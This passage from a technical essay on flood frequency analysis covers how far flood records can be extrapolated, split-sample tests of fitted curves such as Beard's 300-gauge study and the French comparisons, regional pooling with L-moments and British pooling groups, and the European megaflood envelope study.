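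The Texas minimums allow an extrapolation ratio of 1.25 for the 10-year flood and 5 for the hundred-year flood, so they are most lenient for the flood that is hardest to extrapolate to. On the river in the table, 20 years of data would give the hundred-year flood to within about 26% if the analyst knew that the curve was Gumbel. If the analyst also had to estimate the shape, the margin would be about 46%, even if the true shape were zero. Twenty years is a reasonable minimum if 25% is good enough and the Gumbel assumption holds, but hard to defend otherwise.

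The 10-year minimum that England and colleagues set for US federal studies is older than their procedure, since the Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group cited it in 2002 from Bulletin 17B. It is only the point at which an analyst may begin, and it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for the hundred-year flood.

How far to extrapolate has also been a matter of judgement. In 1942 a committee of the Boston Society of Civil Engineers recommended plotting the data and fitting a curve "without any attempt to extend it much beyond the period of record". The committee considered this accurate enough for almost any purpose. The advice is of little use when regulations require an estimate of the hundred-year flood and the gauge has only 30 years of record.

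The Work Group addressed the same problem in its answer to the owner of a trailer park. After a severe flood, the owner downloaded the river's data, applied the federal method and calculated that this had been a 5,320-year flood and that the park stood above the 6,000-year level. The owner wanted the flood agency to certify this. The agency would say only that the flood had been more than twice as big as the hundred-year flood and that the park was outside the hundred-year flood plain.

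The committee sided with the agency and set no fixed limit. It wrote that the main constraint on extrapolation is how much uncertainty the user can tolerate. Some extrapolation is unavoidable, but hydrologists have no agreed way to measure the error from choosing the wrong formula for it. The committee therefore advised people to extrapolate only when and as far as necessary, to look for independent evidence, and not to put much trust in the result. Extrapolating to work out exactly how rare a past flood was is generally unnecessary, because the answer doesn't change how to manage the river.

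The committee treated the 500-year flood as an acceptable target because Bulletin 17B's worked examples go that far. It inferred from them a consensus that such extrapolation is acceptable, "even if not necessarily accurate or reliable". The committee gives 20 to 60 years as the usual length of record, so a 500-year target means an extrapolation ratio of about 8 to 25. When a design needs even longer extrapolation and no other evidence supports it, the committee suggested considering a different design that would fail less catastrophically. This is probably its most useful advice, because a safer design helps even if the estimate is badly wrong.

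British guidance is much stricter about relying on one gauge. The Environment Agency tells analysts to pool the gauge's data with records from similar rivers unless the record is more than twice as long as the largest return period they need, or they have added historical floods to it. Without historical floods, estimating the hundred-year flood from one gauge alone therefore requires more than 200 years of measurements, which is an extrapolation ratio below one half. On the river in the table, 200 years would reduce the margin of error to between 14% and 18%, depending on the true shape.

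The rule comes from the 1999 Flood Estimation Handbook, and the Environment Agency allows some flexibility in applying it. Analysts can give the river's own record extra weight in the pooled estimate, and they should consider the quality of the data and whether the river is unusual. The British and American rules differ so widely partly because the American ten-year minimum is the least data with which analysts may fit a curve at all, while the British threshold is the point at which a river's record is good enough to use without data from other rivers.

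### Do real records vary like simulated ones?

A simulation measures error only under the distribution the hydrologist chose, so it can't reveal a kind of flood that this distribution leaves out. Real records offer a partial check, because if the distribution is right, they should vary from one to another about as much as the simulated ones do.

*Effect of Period of Record on Flood Prediction* reports that floods predicted from different ten-year periods of real records differed by as much as 59%. The paper also warns that a mathematical fit gives a single precise answer for each set of data, which encourages too much confidence in that answer. But differences as large as 59% don't show that anything is wrong with the standard curves. Even on the river in the table, where the curve is known to be Gumbel, estimates of the hundred-year flood from ten-year records range from about 36% too low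 to 36% too high.

Skewness is a more sensitive test because it depends heavily on the few largest floods, but it is also hard to measure. *Sensitivity analysis of flood frequency to the length of the data recording period* compared records of different lengths at 15 gauges in Iran's Karkheh basin. Longer records generally gave steadier flood estimates, but skewness was less consistent across gauges, especially in the short records.

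Part of the problem is that, by the ordinary formula, the skewness of n numbers cannot exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1), however heavy the tail of the distribution they came from. For ten numbers, the limit is 2.67. A fair comparison therefore compares short real records with simulated records of the same length.

In 1975, the US hydrologists Matalas, Slack and Wallis simulated flood peaks from various commonly used distributions and compared the skewness of the simulated records with that of real records from 14 regions covering the 48 contiguous US states. *Multiscaling and skew separation in regional floods* (Dawdy and Gupta, 1995) reports that, for a given average skewness, the real records varied more in skewness than the simulated ones in all 14 regions. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference.

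Rivers in the same region may have different distributions, so that real differences between them add to the differences due to chance. The regional skewness that the US federal method requires analysts to use would then be less reliable than the simulations imply. Or floods may have heavier tails than the standard curves, so that a few records contain one enormous flood and most contain none. In that case a record has to be longer than the simulations indicate, as in the last column of the table. Both explanations could be true. Koutsoyiannis's long rainfall records support the second, though only for rain, because a single heavy-tailed shape could explain their varied skewness.

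A good fit to the data would not show that a curve is correct. The Environment Agency cites a 2017 study by Kjeldsen and others that tried several families of curves on groups of similar British rivers. A three-parameter family called Kappa 3 fitted acceptably in 90% of the groups, but it was the best fit in only 37%, and the runner-up was best in 27%. Switching from the runner-up to Kappa 3 lowers flood estimates by only about 2% on average. The Environment Agency tells analysts to choose whichever family fits best, but says there is no way of knowing which is correct.

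## Checking flood estimates against long real records

In a split-sample test, an analyst fits a curve to part of a long record and then counts how many floods in the rest exceed the estimated 10-year or 100-year level. Unlike a simulation, the test uses the river's later floods, so it does not depend on an assumed true curve.

### What a reliable method should score

An analyst with a 60-year record might use 30 years to fit the flood estimates and reserve the other 30 to check them. If the estimate of the ten-year flood is right, each reserved year has a 10% chance of exceeding it, so the analyst expects three exceedances. Even with a correct estimate, there is about a 4% chance of no exceedances and a 7% chance of six or more, so the check would catch only a large error. For the hundred-year flood, the expected number is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance of no exceedances if the estimate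 is correct.

One river therefore provides very little evidence about rare floods, so analysts add up the results from many. Two hundred such records contain 6,000 reserved station-years (a station-year is one year of record at one gauge). A reliable method should give about 600 exceedances of the ten-year flood and 60 of the hundred-year flood. If the gauges were independent, the hundred-year count would usually fall between 45 and 75.

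Even the right family of curves will usually give a count above 60, because the expected probability is higher than the intended 1%. For Gumbel rivers with 30 years of data, the expected count is about 79, so a count of 80 would not be evidence against the curve.

### Comparing curves with the data behind them

Early American comparisons were less demanding because analysts tested each curve against the same floods they had used to fit it. The USGS plotted about 100 long records on several kinds of plotting paper, including lognormal and Gumbel. The misfits followed regional patterns, which convinced Benson that no distribution had general support.

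The regional patterns are weaker evidence than they look. In New England, Benson found that five or six major storms had caused the three or four highest floods at most of the 164 gauges studied. One great storm can put an unusually high point at the end of every plot in a region and bend them all upwards, even if the region's true distribution is the same as everywhere else's. The conclusion may well be right, but neighbouring records do not confirm it independently.

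In 1966, a government task force complained that federal agencies' inconsistent methods were confusing state and local authorities. A more formal comparison followed, which Benson (1968) reported in *Uniform Flood-Frequency Estimating Methods for Federal Agencies*. An interagency group chose ten records of 40 to 97 years, 552 station-years in all, from rivers draining between 16 and 36,800 square miles. Agencies fitted six methods to these records, applying most methods more than once, and produced 14 sets of estimates.

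The estimates for some rivers differed greatly. The Llano River in Texas had 51 years of record, and its estimated hundred-year flood ranged from about 6,100 cubic metres per second with a Gumbel curve to 150,000 with a log-Gumbel curve (a Gumbel curve fitted to the logarithms of the flows). Two computations that fitted a log-Gumbel curve to the same floods differed by a factor of almost two. For the Wenatchee River in Washington, the highest estimate was only 1.6 times the lowest. The group's statistical consultants were not surprised by these differences and said they all lay within the uncertainty at such return periods.

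To rank the methods, the group read the 2-, 5-, 10-, 25- and 50-year floods off the plotted data and measured how far each curve lay from them. Eight records were long enough for the 50-year comparison. For the 50-year flood, the Gumbel curves were on average 17% to 22% too low, the log-Gumbel curves 66% to 125% too high, and the log-Pearson Type III curves 7% to 12% too low. The lognormal curves came closest, averaging from 9% too low to 4% too high.

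But at 50 years the data consist of one or two floods whose true return periods nobody knows. When the group repeated the exercise with Hazen's plotting position, the basic log-Pearson curves came within 5% on average, and the lognormal ones were about 10% too high. So the ranking of the two leading methods depended on the plotting convention. The group had also excluded any record with a single outstandingly high flood, to avoid arguing about how to treat it. Those records would have tested the upper tail most severely.

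### Beard's test on 300 gauges

In 1974 Leo Beard, of the University of Texas at Austin, completed a much larger test for the Water Resources Council, the federal body that had set the standard. The USGS printed a summary in Bulletin 17B. Beard compared eight methods on 300 gauges with 14,200 station-years of record. He split each gauge's record into two sets of alternate years, averaging 23 years each, then fitted every method to each set and counted the floods in the other.

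The table gives results for seven of the methods. The middle columns show how often floods in the reserved half exceeded the estimated levels. For the last column, Beard fitted the curves to the complete records.

| Method | Years exceeding the "100-year" flood | Years exceeding the "1,000-year" flood | Gauges with a flood above the full-record "1,000-year" level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pearson III, regional skewness | 1.7% | 0.45% | 20 |
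| Log-Pearson III, gauge's own skewness | 2.3% | 1.05% | 14 |
| Lognormal | 1.5% | 0.41% | 18 |
| Gumbel | 3.2% | 1.09% | 77 |
| Gamma, two parameters | 3.1% | 1.10% | 68 |
| Gamma, three parameters | 2.4% | 0.92% | 56 |
| Log-Gumbel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 1 |

If the logarithms of the floods were exactly normal, sampling error in a 23-year fit would raise the chance of exceeding the estimated hundred-year flood in any year from 1% to about 1.6%, and the estimated thousand-year flood from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The lognormal curve and the log-Pearson curve with regional skewness came close to the 1.6% figure at the hundred-year level. Floods exceeded the Gumbel curve's hundred-year level about once in 32 years, or about 3% a year.

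The errors were much larger at the 1,000-year level, where the extrapolation ratio was about 43. Floods exceeded the Gumbel estimate of the 1,000-year flood about once every 92 years. They exceeded even the estimates from the two best methods about once every 220 to 240 years.

The last column overstates the accuracy of the log-Pearson curve with the gauge's own skewness. Its count matches the roughly 14 floods that 14,200 station-years should contain above the true 1,000-year levels, and the summary in Bulletin 17B treats this as evidence for the method. But Beard had fitted the curves to the same huge floods, which pulled the curves up, as the largest flood did on the invented river. When Beard tested the method on floods left out of the fit, they exceeded its 1,000-year level about ten times as often as they should have. The complete records were also twice as long, which explains part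 of the difference.

The eighth method was another version of the Gumbel fit, which automatically discarded up to two of the highest floods if they looked too extreme for the curve. At 253 of the 300 gauges, at least one flood exceeded the method's 1,000-year level.

Beard also checked whether the two halves of a record gave similar probabilities for the river's largest flood. On one of his measures, where zero means perfect agreement, the log-Gumbel curve scored 0.21 and the log-Pearson curve with regional skewness scored 0.24. The lognormal curve scored 0.45, and the log-Pearson curve with the gauge's own skewness scored 0.74. The log-Gumbel curve was the most consistent on this measure but still inaccurate, since floods exceeded its hundred-year level only about once in 430 years.

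Beard put alternate years in each half to remove the effect of any trend. This also made the test easier than real forecasting, in which the analyst has only past years from which to estimate later floods. He found no statistically significant tendency for flood years to cluster, but his error rates are probably too optimistic for rivers whose flood risk shifts over decades.

### How much the evidence decided

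The Water Resources Council adopted the log-Pearson Type III distribution in 1967, seven years before Beard's test. Benson acknowledged that the consultants had no rigorous criterion for choosing a method and that no single test satisfied everyone in the group, so the members decided they could justify a choice on administrative grounds. The ten records did count against the Gumbel, log-Gumbel and gamma curves. Of the three methods left, the group preferred log-Pearson because some agencies already used it and it had published instructions and computer programs. It could also fit skewed records, and it included the lognormal as a special case.

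The group did not test hand-drawn curves, although Benson had favoured them a few years earlier. He now wrote that the curve fitter's faith in his own judgement "is frequently not shared by others", and a national programme needed a method that would give the same result whichever office applied it.

Benson admitted that ten records were a small sample but doubted that more would have changed the conclusions. Beard's results partly support this, since the Gumbel and gamma curves did badly again. Those results also gave the agencies a good reason to stop relying on a gauge's own skewness. But Beard found little difference in bias between log-Pearson with regional skewness and the lognormal, and the case for log-Pearson rested mainly on its better consistency. The working group that prepared Bulletin 17B did not reconsider the choice of distribution.

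The evidence therefore ruled out several poor methods, and the choice among the rest was based on the need for uniformity. European countries have not agreed on a common method. The Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Review of Applied European Flood Frequency Analysis Methods* (2012) reports that they often chose a method because it was traditional or had worked on a few local rivers, without comparing methods objectively.

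### Scoring reliability and stability

*Data-based comparison of frequency analysis methods* (Renard et al., 2013) proposed a general way to compare methods by how well they predict new floods instead of how well they fit old ones. Kochanek, Renard and colleagues applied it to daily flows from 1,076 gauges in *A data-based comparison of flood frequency analysis methods used in France* (2014). They fitted Gumbel and GEV curves using a gauge's own data, regional information, or both. They also tested two versions of SHYREG, a computer model that simulates storms and converts the rain into river flow. At each of the 483 gauges with more than 40 years of data, they chose 20 years at random for fitting and kept the rest for checking.

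One of their reliability scores uses the number of exceedances, as in Beard's test, and another uses the largest flood in the reserved years. Suppose a gauge has 25 reserved years, and the fitted curve gives a 90% chance that any one year stays below that flood. The chance that all 25 years stay below it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 25 times, or 7%. If the curves are right, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 across the gauges. Too many values near 100 mean that the method underestimates large floods.

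To measure stability, Kochanek and colleagues fitted each method to two separate sets of data and divided the difference between the two estimates by their average. Estimates of 200 and 300 cubic metres per second give 0.4, and identical estimates give zero. They used stability only to distinguish between methods of similar reliability, because a method can give the same wrong estimate every time.

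The GEV curve did badly on both counts when fitted to a gauge's own 20 years. At about 20% of the gauges, the estimated shape parameter was wrongly negative, which gave the curve an upper limit, and a flood in the reserved years exceeded it. Gumbel curves avoided this problem and were acceptable in the parts of France with an oceanic climate, but their estimates were too low on Mediterranean rivers.

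The best results came from the version of SHYREG that used the gauge's own flow data and from GEV curves that combined local with regional data. When fitted to only ten years of data, these two methods lost little accuracy, while GEV curves fitted to local data alone became much worse. None of the methods that ignored the gauge's own flow data was reliable.

These scores reflect sampling error as well as the choice of curve. The reliability test assumes that a good estimate equals the true flood level exactly, so sampling error worsens a method's score even if its family of curves is right. The scores are therefore useful to an engineer who must pick a method with 20 years of data, but they are a poor guide to which distribution floods follow.

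Errors in the hundred-year flood are harder to detect from these counts than errors in the ten-year flood. Kochanek and colleagues warn that this is mostly why the leading methods appeared to do better on the hundred-year flood. If a method's estimate of the hundred-year flood is really the 50-year flood, 20 reserved years will still contain no exceedances two-thirds of the time.

### What a century of data can check

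A century of data can reveal a large error in an estimate of the 50-year flood, but not a moderate one. Suppose a gauge has 100 years of data, none of which were used to make the estimate. If the estimate is correct, floods should exceed it about twice in that record. If the estimated level is really the ten-year flood, floods will exceed it about ten times and the mistake will be obvious. If it is really the 25-year flood, the expected number is four, but a correct estimate would be exceeded four or more times in 14% of such records.

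If a flood level is correctly estimated as the 1,000-year flood, there is a 90% chance that no flood will exceed it in a 100-year record. If it is actually the 200-year flood, that chance is still 61%. An analyst would need about 3,000 years of records without an exceedance to be 95% confident that the return period was at least 1,000 years.

For this reason, Kochanek and colleagues drew no conclusions about floods rarer than the hundred-year flood. They argue that methods which fail within that range can be discarded, since nothing suggests that they would do better for rarer floods. Success within that range is much weaker evidence, because a method that succeeds there may still fail for rarer floods.

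### What more gauges add

Combining records from many gauges raises this limit considerably. For the European review, the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology and its partners assembled 162,813 station-years from 4,105 sites in 13 countries. If every estimate were correct, these records should contain about 163 exceedances of the 1,000-year flood and 16 of the 10,000-year flood.

Such a total checks only the average estimate. Suppose that half the "1,000-year" floods really have a return period of 526 years and the other half 10,000 years. The average annual chance is still 0.1%, so the total would look right even though every estimate was wrong. An accurate average may be good enough for an insurer that covers many sites, but the owner of a single dam needs an accurate estimate for that dam.

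Shared storms reduce what each extra gauge contributes. If K gauges have an average correlation r between their annual floods, then for estimating the average flood they are worth

K/(1 + r(K − 1))

independent gauges. Benson found a typical correlation of 0.26 between the 164 New England gauges, which makes them worth fewer than four. Adding gauges in the same region hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, however large K becomes.

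Benson illustrated the problem with an imaginary region where one storm each year causes an equally rare flood at all 100 gauges. After 50 years, the region has 5,000 station-years of data, but its largest storm has occurred only once. The flood from that storm may actually be the 25-year flood or the 80-year flood, and we cannot determine which by adding records from the other 99 gauges.

The formula applies to averages, but shared storms also make counts of rare floods less certain. If 14 exceedances were expected at independent gauges, a count between about 7 and 21 would be unremarkable. If every storm that caused an exceedance caused one at four gauges, the range would widen to between 0 and about 29. The Gumbel curve's count of 77 gauges in Beard's test would still be far too high. The three leading methods, with counts of 14, 18 and 20, would be impossible to tell apart, and their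 counts are close even without shared storms. Beard concluded that a definitive split-sample test would need more than 300 records of about 50 years each.

Gauges that are far apart record fewer of the same storms, so a continental collection adds more information than a dense local network. But the European records average only about 40 years and mostly cover the same recent decades. If a rare cause of flooding did not occur anywhere in that time, the 162,813 station-years of data would contain no sign of it.

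## Pooling records from similar rivers

A hydrologist who needs to estimate the hundred-year flood from 30 years of measurements can add records from similar rivers. Ten such rivers with 50 years each provide 500 station-years, in which a flood with a 1% annual chance should occur about five times. Hydrologists call this trading space for time. Hosking and Wallis (1997) warn in *Regional Frequency Analysis*, the standard account, that 500 station-years provide less information than 500 years on one river. No two rivers flood in exactly the same way, and neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storms.

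### The index-flood method

Rivers differ most obviously in size, so the analyst first removes size from the comparison. The usual method, which Dalrymple described for the USGS in 1960, is to divide every annual peak by the river's typical flood, called the index flood. Hosking and Wallis use the mean annual flood as the index, while British analysts use the median. With the mean, a peak of 600 cubic metres per second on a river with a mean of 300 becomes 2, and so does a peak of 40 on a stream with a mean of 20.

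The method assumes that the scaled floods on all rivers in the pooling group follow the same growth curve. The analyst checks whether the scaled records differ by more than chance would explain, then averages them to obtain the curve. To estimate the T-year flood on the river of interest, the analyst multiplies that river's index flood by the growth factor for T years.

With pooling, the analyst needs the river's own record only to estimate the mean. On the river used earlier to compare record lengths, 20 years of data gave the hundred-year flood only to within about 46% if the analyst also had to estimate the shape. If a pooling group could supply the exact growth curve, only the error in the mean would remain, about 19%.

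Pooling also allows estimates for rivers that nobody has measured. Most British flood studies concern such places, according to *Improving the FEH statistical procedures for flood frequency estimation* (Kjeldsen, Jones and Bayliss, 2008). The analyst then has to estimate the index flood from the basin's area, rainfall, soils and lakes, which adds a large error. About one time in three, the true median flood differs from the estimate by more than a factor of 1.43. Vesuviano and Griffin got the same figure in 2025 with much longer records, so the error seems to come from the equation rather than a lack of data.

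Hosking and Wallis list five assumptions behind the method. The floods at each gauge come from one unchanging distribution, and each year is independent of the last. Floods at different gauges are independent, the gauges' growth curves are identical, and the analyst has chosen the right family of curves. Hosking and Wallis concede that river data are unlikely to satisfy the last three, but they argue that the method still gives useful estimates in simulations that break these assumptions in realistic ways.

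### L-moments and two tests

To average growth curves, the analyst needs a few numbers that describe each one. Hosking and Wallis use L-moments, which are averages of the differences in size between floods.

The L-scale is half the average gap between the floods in two years picked at random from a record. Dividing it by the mean flood gives the L-CV, a measure of how much the floods vary. The L-skewness uses three random years. It is a third of the average amount by which the gap between the largest and middle floods exceeds the gap between the middle and smallest, divided by the L-scale. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution and 0.170 for a Gumbel one, and higher values within the GEV family mean a heavier upper tail. The invented river with twenty peaks has an L-CV of 0.164 and an L-skewness of 0.163, so a Gumbel curve suits it well. The L-kurtosis is a similar calculation with four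 years, comparing the gap between the largest and smallest floods with the gap between the two middle ones.

The pooled L-CV and L-skewness are averages across the gauges, weighted by years of record. If the analyst uses the GEV family, the pooled L-skewness determines the shape parameter and the pooled L-CV then determines the scale.

Before averaging, the analyst looks for gauges that stand apart from the rest. For gauge i in a group of N, Hosking and Wallis calculate a discordancy measure

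D_i = (N/3)(u_i − ū)ᵀ A⁻¹ (u_i − ū)

Here u_i is the vector of the gauge's L-CV, L-skewness and L-kurtosis, and ū is the group's average vector. The matrix A, the sum of (u_i − ū)(u_i − ū)ᵀ over all gauges, describes how the gauges scatter around that average. In a group of 15 or more gauges, a value above 3 is a reason to look more closely at that gauge's data.

Hosking and Wallis applied this to 17 large rivers in the south-eastern United States. Only the Choctawhatchee River at Caryville, Florida, exceeded the threshold, with a discordancy of 3.38, because of one very large flood in 1929. The Flint River in Georgia, 150 miles away, also had its largest flood on record that year, so they found no clear reason to doubt the measurement. A high discordancy is a reason to check a gauge, but it doesn't justify discarding a flood from the record.

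The second test asks whether the group as a whole shares a growth curve. The analyst calculates V, the standard deviation of the gauges' L-CVs, weighted by record length. A computer then simulates several hundred groups with the same record lengths, in which every river does follow one curve, and calculates V for each. The heterogeneity statistic is

H = (V − average simulated V) / (standard deviation of simulated V)

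Hosking and Wallis accept a group as similar enough if H is below 1 and consider it definitely mixed if H is 2 or more. *Heterogeneity measures in hydrological frequency analysis* criticizes existing measures for assuming a particular distribution and for depending on group size, which makes it hard to rank groups.

### A worked example with four gauges

The table uses statistics that Hosking and Wallis give for four of the 17 rivers. Flows are in cubic metres per second. The second-to-last column comes from GEV curves fitted to each gauge alone, and the last column from GEV curves fitted to the pooled L-moments.

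| Gauge | Years | Mean annual flood | L-CV | L-skewness | 100-year flood, own record | 100-year flood, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choctawhatchee, Caryville | 61 | 1,047 | 0.302 | 0.432 | 4,130 | 3,450 |
| Flint, Montezuma | 84 | 863 | 0.310 | 0.225 | 2,620 | 2,850 |
| Basin of 3,495 square miles | 48 | 1,202 | 0.292 | 0.306 | 3,940 | 3,960 |
| Basin of 2,690 square miles | 51 | 735 | 0.271 | 0.277 | 2,200 | 2,420 |

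The discordancy measure is useless for a group of four gauges, because the formula gives exactly 1 for each. The heterogeneity test still works, and the group passes it. The weighted standard deviation of the L-CVs is 0.014, whereas chance alone would give roughly 0.023 ± 0.010, so H is about −0.9.

Weighting by years of record gives a pooled L-CV of 0.296 and a pooled L-skewness of 0.303. The matching GEV curve has a shape parameter of 0.20 and a hundred-year growth factor of 3.30. Multiplying 3.30 by the Choctawhatchee's mean flood of 1,047 gives a hundred-year flood of 3,450. The river's own record gives a shape parameter of 0.37 and a hundred-year flood of 4,130. Pooling therefore lowers the estimate by about a sixth.

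The lower figure isn't clearly better. A British formula from Kjeldsen and colleagues gives the L-skewness of a 61-year record a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.43 could differ from 0.30 by chance. The difference could also be a real feature of the river, which the H test would not detect because it compares only L-CVs. The 1929 flood still influences the pooled curve considerably. Removing the Choctawhatchee lowers the growth factor from 3.30 to 3.09 at 100 years and from 5.8 to 5.0 at 1,000 years.

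### How large a pooling group should be

Until 1999, British analysts used eleven fixed regions, each with its own growth curve. A region could combine rivers with very different sizes and soils, and estimates changed abruptly at its borders. The Flood Estimation Handbook replaced the regions with a separate pooling group for each site. Its statistical volume, *Statistical procedures for flood frequency estimation* (Robson and Reed, 1999), describes how to select each group. The analyst ranked about 1,000 gauges by their similarity to the site in basin area, average rainfall and soil, and added them in order until the group was large enough.

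A group was large enough if it had five station-years for every year of return period, or 500 station-years for the hundred-year flood and 1,000 for the 200-year flood. Kjeldsen and colleagues report that the handbook called this a rule of thumb and that it came from intuition rather than any particular analysis. Because each return period had its own group, the estimates could be inconsistent. A 2003 review by Morris found a site where the estimated 200-year flood was smaller than the estimated 10-year flood.

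For the 2008 revision, Kjeldsen and colleagues tested different group sizes on 602 gauges. They treated each gauge as if it had no record, estimated its growth factor from a pooling group, and compared the result with the growth factor from the gauge's own record. Errors dropped quickly as the group grew to about 300 station-years, stayed level up to about 500, and then slowly rose. The best size was about the same for 20-, 50- and 100-year floods. They therefore kept 500 station-years but applied it to every return period, so only the hundred-year flood still has five station-years per year of return period.

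Errors rise in larger groups because each added river resembles the target less than the one before. Extra data reduce sampling error but can't remove the bias from including dissimilar rivers. Hosking and Wallis similarly found little benefit in using more than about 20 gauges.

For the 2025 update, Vesuviano and Griffin tried group sizes from 100 to 2,000 station-years and settled on 800. They now measure similarity by a basin's area, rainfall, lakes, floodplain and soil permeability, with much less weight on area than in 2008. They also dropped the separate procedure for basins under 40 square kilometres, which had been added to the standard software only in 2021, because with longer records the general method worked better on small basins too. They suggest that the earlier pattern may have been partly due to sampling chance.

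### Measured gains in accuracy

The British comparisons score each method by the typical difference, on a logarithmic scale, between the pooled growth factor and the one from a gauge's own record. Lower is better, and 0.25 corresponds to a difference of about 28%. Vesuviano and Griffin report these scores for 378 gauges on mostly rural rivers:

| Source of the growth curve | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
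|---|---|---|
| One average for the whole country | 0.283 | 0.455 |
| Averages for fixed regions | 0.268 | 0.437 |
| 2008 pooling groups | 0.260 | 0.435 |
| 2025 pooling groups | 0.248 | 0.417 |

For the hundred-year flood, choosing similar rivers reduces the typical difference from 33% with a single national curve to 28%, a modest improvement for a lot of work. These figures probably understate the improvement, because the benchmark is itself estimated from a few decades of data, so even a perfect growth curve would differ from it.

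Better data seem to have helped more than better methods. The 2008 method scored 0.313 for the hundred-year flood when it was new and scores 0.260 on the current data. Vesuviano and Griffin attribute much of the improvement to quality control. Of the 602 gauges behind the 2008 revision, the national archive now rates 257 as unsuitable for pooling because their measurements of high flows are too unreliable. Some of the improvement must also come from longer records, which make the benchmark more stable.

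These scores can't show whether pooling beats a single long record, because they use the single record's estimate as the true value. Hosking and Wallis make that comparison with simulations and conclude that pooling gives much more accurate estimates even when the rivers differ moderately. The French tests by Kochanek and colleagues offer some support from real floods, since adding regional data made GEV curves much more reliable.

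### Rivers that are not alike

Benson rejected the index-flood method for American rivers in 1962 because floods on large rivers vary less from year to year, relative to their average, than floods on small ones. A growth curve from small basins would therefore be too steep for a large one. Hosking and Wallis reply that the extra data improves estimates more than moderate differences of this kind worsen them. Modern pooling groups also reduce the problem by matching basins on area.

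Matching works much less well for the shape of the curve. In the 2025 data, the best set of five basin properties explains 47% of the variation in L-CV between rivers, but the best equation for L-skewness explains under 4%. Some of the unexplained variation is sampling noise. But L-skewness governs how fast the curve rises far beyond the data, and nobody can yet predict from basin properties which British rivers have heavier tails.

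Kjeldsen and colleagues show how much pooling can change the estimate for the River Blackwater at Stisted, in eastern England. The river has 34 years of usable flood data, with a slightly negative L-skewness. The official curve fitted to this record alone gives a hundred-year flood of 1.8 times the median flood and an upper limit on flood size of about 3.3 times the median. Pooling the river with the 14 most similar gauges raises the hundred-year estimate to 2.5 times the median and removes the upper limit. Treating the Blackwater as unmeasured and using only other rivers gives an estimate of 3.0 times the median.

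A ceiling inferred from 34 years of records is not very reliable, so pooling probably improves the estimate. But the 15 rivers in the group are not very alike, with L-skewness ranging from −0.21 to 0.39. Their L-CVs and L-skewnesses vary about twice as much as they would by chance alone, according to the formulas in the same report. The group is the best available match on the chosen properties, but it still seems to mix rivers with different growth curves.

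The 2008 procedure allows for this by giving the river's own record extra weight. For the Blackwater, the local record gets 65% of the weight in the pooled L-CV but only 17% in the pooled L-skewness, which a short record measures badly. The same weighting model implies that the true L-skewness of two dissimilar rivers differs by about 0.15 (one standard deviation). A river's own record reaches that accuracy after about 15 years. Even a thousand-year record from a dissimilar river would therefore estimate L-skewness no better than 15 years of local measurements, so pooling has to rely on averaging records from many rivers.

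Hosking and Wallis group rivers by physical properties and keep the flood data for testing the result. They advise against grouping rivers directly by their flood statistics, for example by putting those with a high L-skewness together. Such a group would collect the rivers that happened to have a huge flood during their records, and it would pass the heterogeneity test because the analyst had chosen rivers with similar statistics.

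### Storms that hit many gauges

Gauges on rivers hit by the same storms add less information than an equal number of independent gauges, as Benson found in New England. In the four-river example, the Choctawhatchee and the Flint both had their largest floods in 1929, possibly from the same weather.

The loss of information depends on which statistic the analyst averages. Two rivers can flood in the same years and still have fairly independent estimates of L-skewness, since those estimates depend on a few extreme floods that may not coincide. Vesuviano and Griffin estimated the correlations by repeatedly resampling pairs of British records with at least 40 years in common, then fitted curves showing how correlation declines with the distance between basins. The table applies those curves to a group of 15 gauges with 500 station-years in total, using the earlier formula for equivalent independent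 gauges.

| Typical distance between basins | Correlation of L-CV | Correlation of L-skewness | Independent station-years for L-CV | Independent station-years for L-skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.64 | 0.51 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 km | 0.22 | 0.09 | 120 | 220 |
| 200 km | 0.06 | 0.01 | 270 | 420 |

Hosking and Wallis prefer groups of rivers that are geographically scattered, because floods on rivers far apart are less correlated. The British method tends to produce such groups because it matches basins by their properties, and a similar basin may be hundreds of kilometres away.

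Shared storms make the pooled growth factor less certain without pushing it consistently up or down. They also make two statistical tests less reliable. Kjeldsen and colleagues point out that the usual test of whether a family of curves fits rejects suitable families too often when the gauges are correlated, because its simulations assume independence. The heterogeneity test too often misses real differences, since rivers that share storms look more alike than their true growth curves are. This may partly explain the reassuring H in the four-river example.

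### Could similar rivers have warned of Europe's record floods?

Pooling might also reveal a kind of flood that one river's record lacks. Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, using annual floods from 8,023 gauges between 1810 and 2021, with an average of 51 years of data per gauge. They looked for floods after 1999 that would have surprised anyone who had only the local record. Each flood had to be the largest yet recorded on its river and far outside the normal range of annual floods. Its estimated return period also had to be at least three times that of the previous largest flood, and the river needed at least 20 earlier years of data. They found 510 such "megafloods" on 498 rivers.

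For each flood, Bertola and colleagues excluded the data from that flood onward. They divided Europe into five climate regions and selected rivers from the same region with a similar basin area, average flood and year-to-year variability. They then plotted flood size against basin area and drew a line just high enough that no earlier flood in the group lay above it. They used this line, called an envelope, to estimate the worst flood that could be expected.

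The later megaflood stayed below the envelope in 95.5% of cases. On the River Ahr in Germany, the 2021 flood reached 0.80 cubic metres per second for each square kilometre of basin, and the envelope from 590 similar rivers was 1.57. The largest earlier floods in that group included ones in Romania, Bulgaria and Serbia, which a purely German study would have missed. For the 2002 flood on the Kamp in Austria and the 2009 flood on the Derwent in north-west England, the envelope was also about twice the size of the flood. Changing the criteria for similarity altered the list of rivers but had little effect on the envelopes.

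A line can cover nearly every flood just by being very high, so the 95.5% alone doesn't show that the envelope estimates flood sizes well. Only 9.6% of the megafloods were between 75% and 150% of the envelope, and more than 85% were below 75% of it. Simple ranking would also produce high coverage. If a group already contains 19 record floods, a new one from the same distribution has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the envelope will cover it 95% of the time. The groups in the three examples were much larger, with between 196 and 824 rivers.

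The study gives good evidence that floods which look impossible on one river fall within the range of what similar rivers have already produced. That weakens the case for treating them as freak events and supports looking well beyond national borders for comparable rivers. It provides much less evidence about how large the next record flood on a particular river will be.

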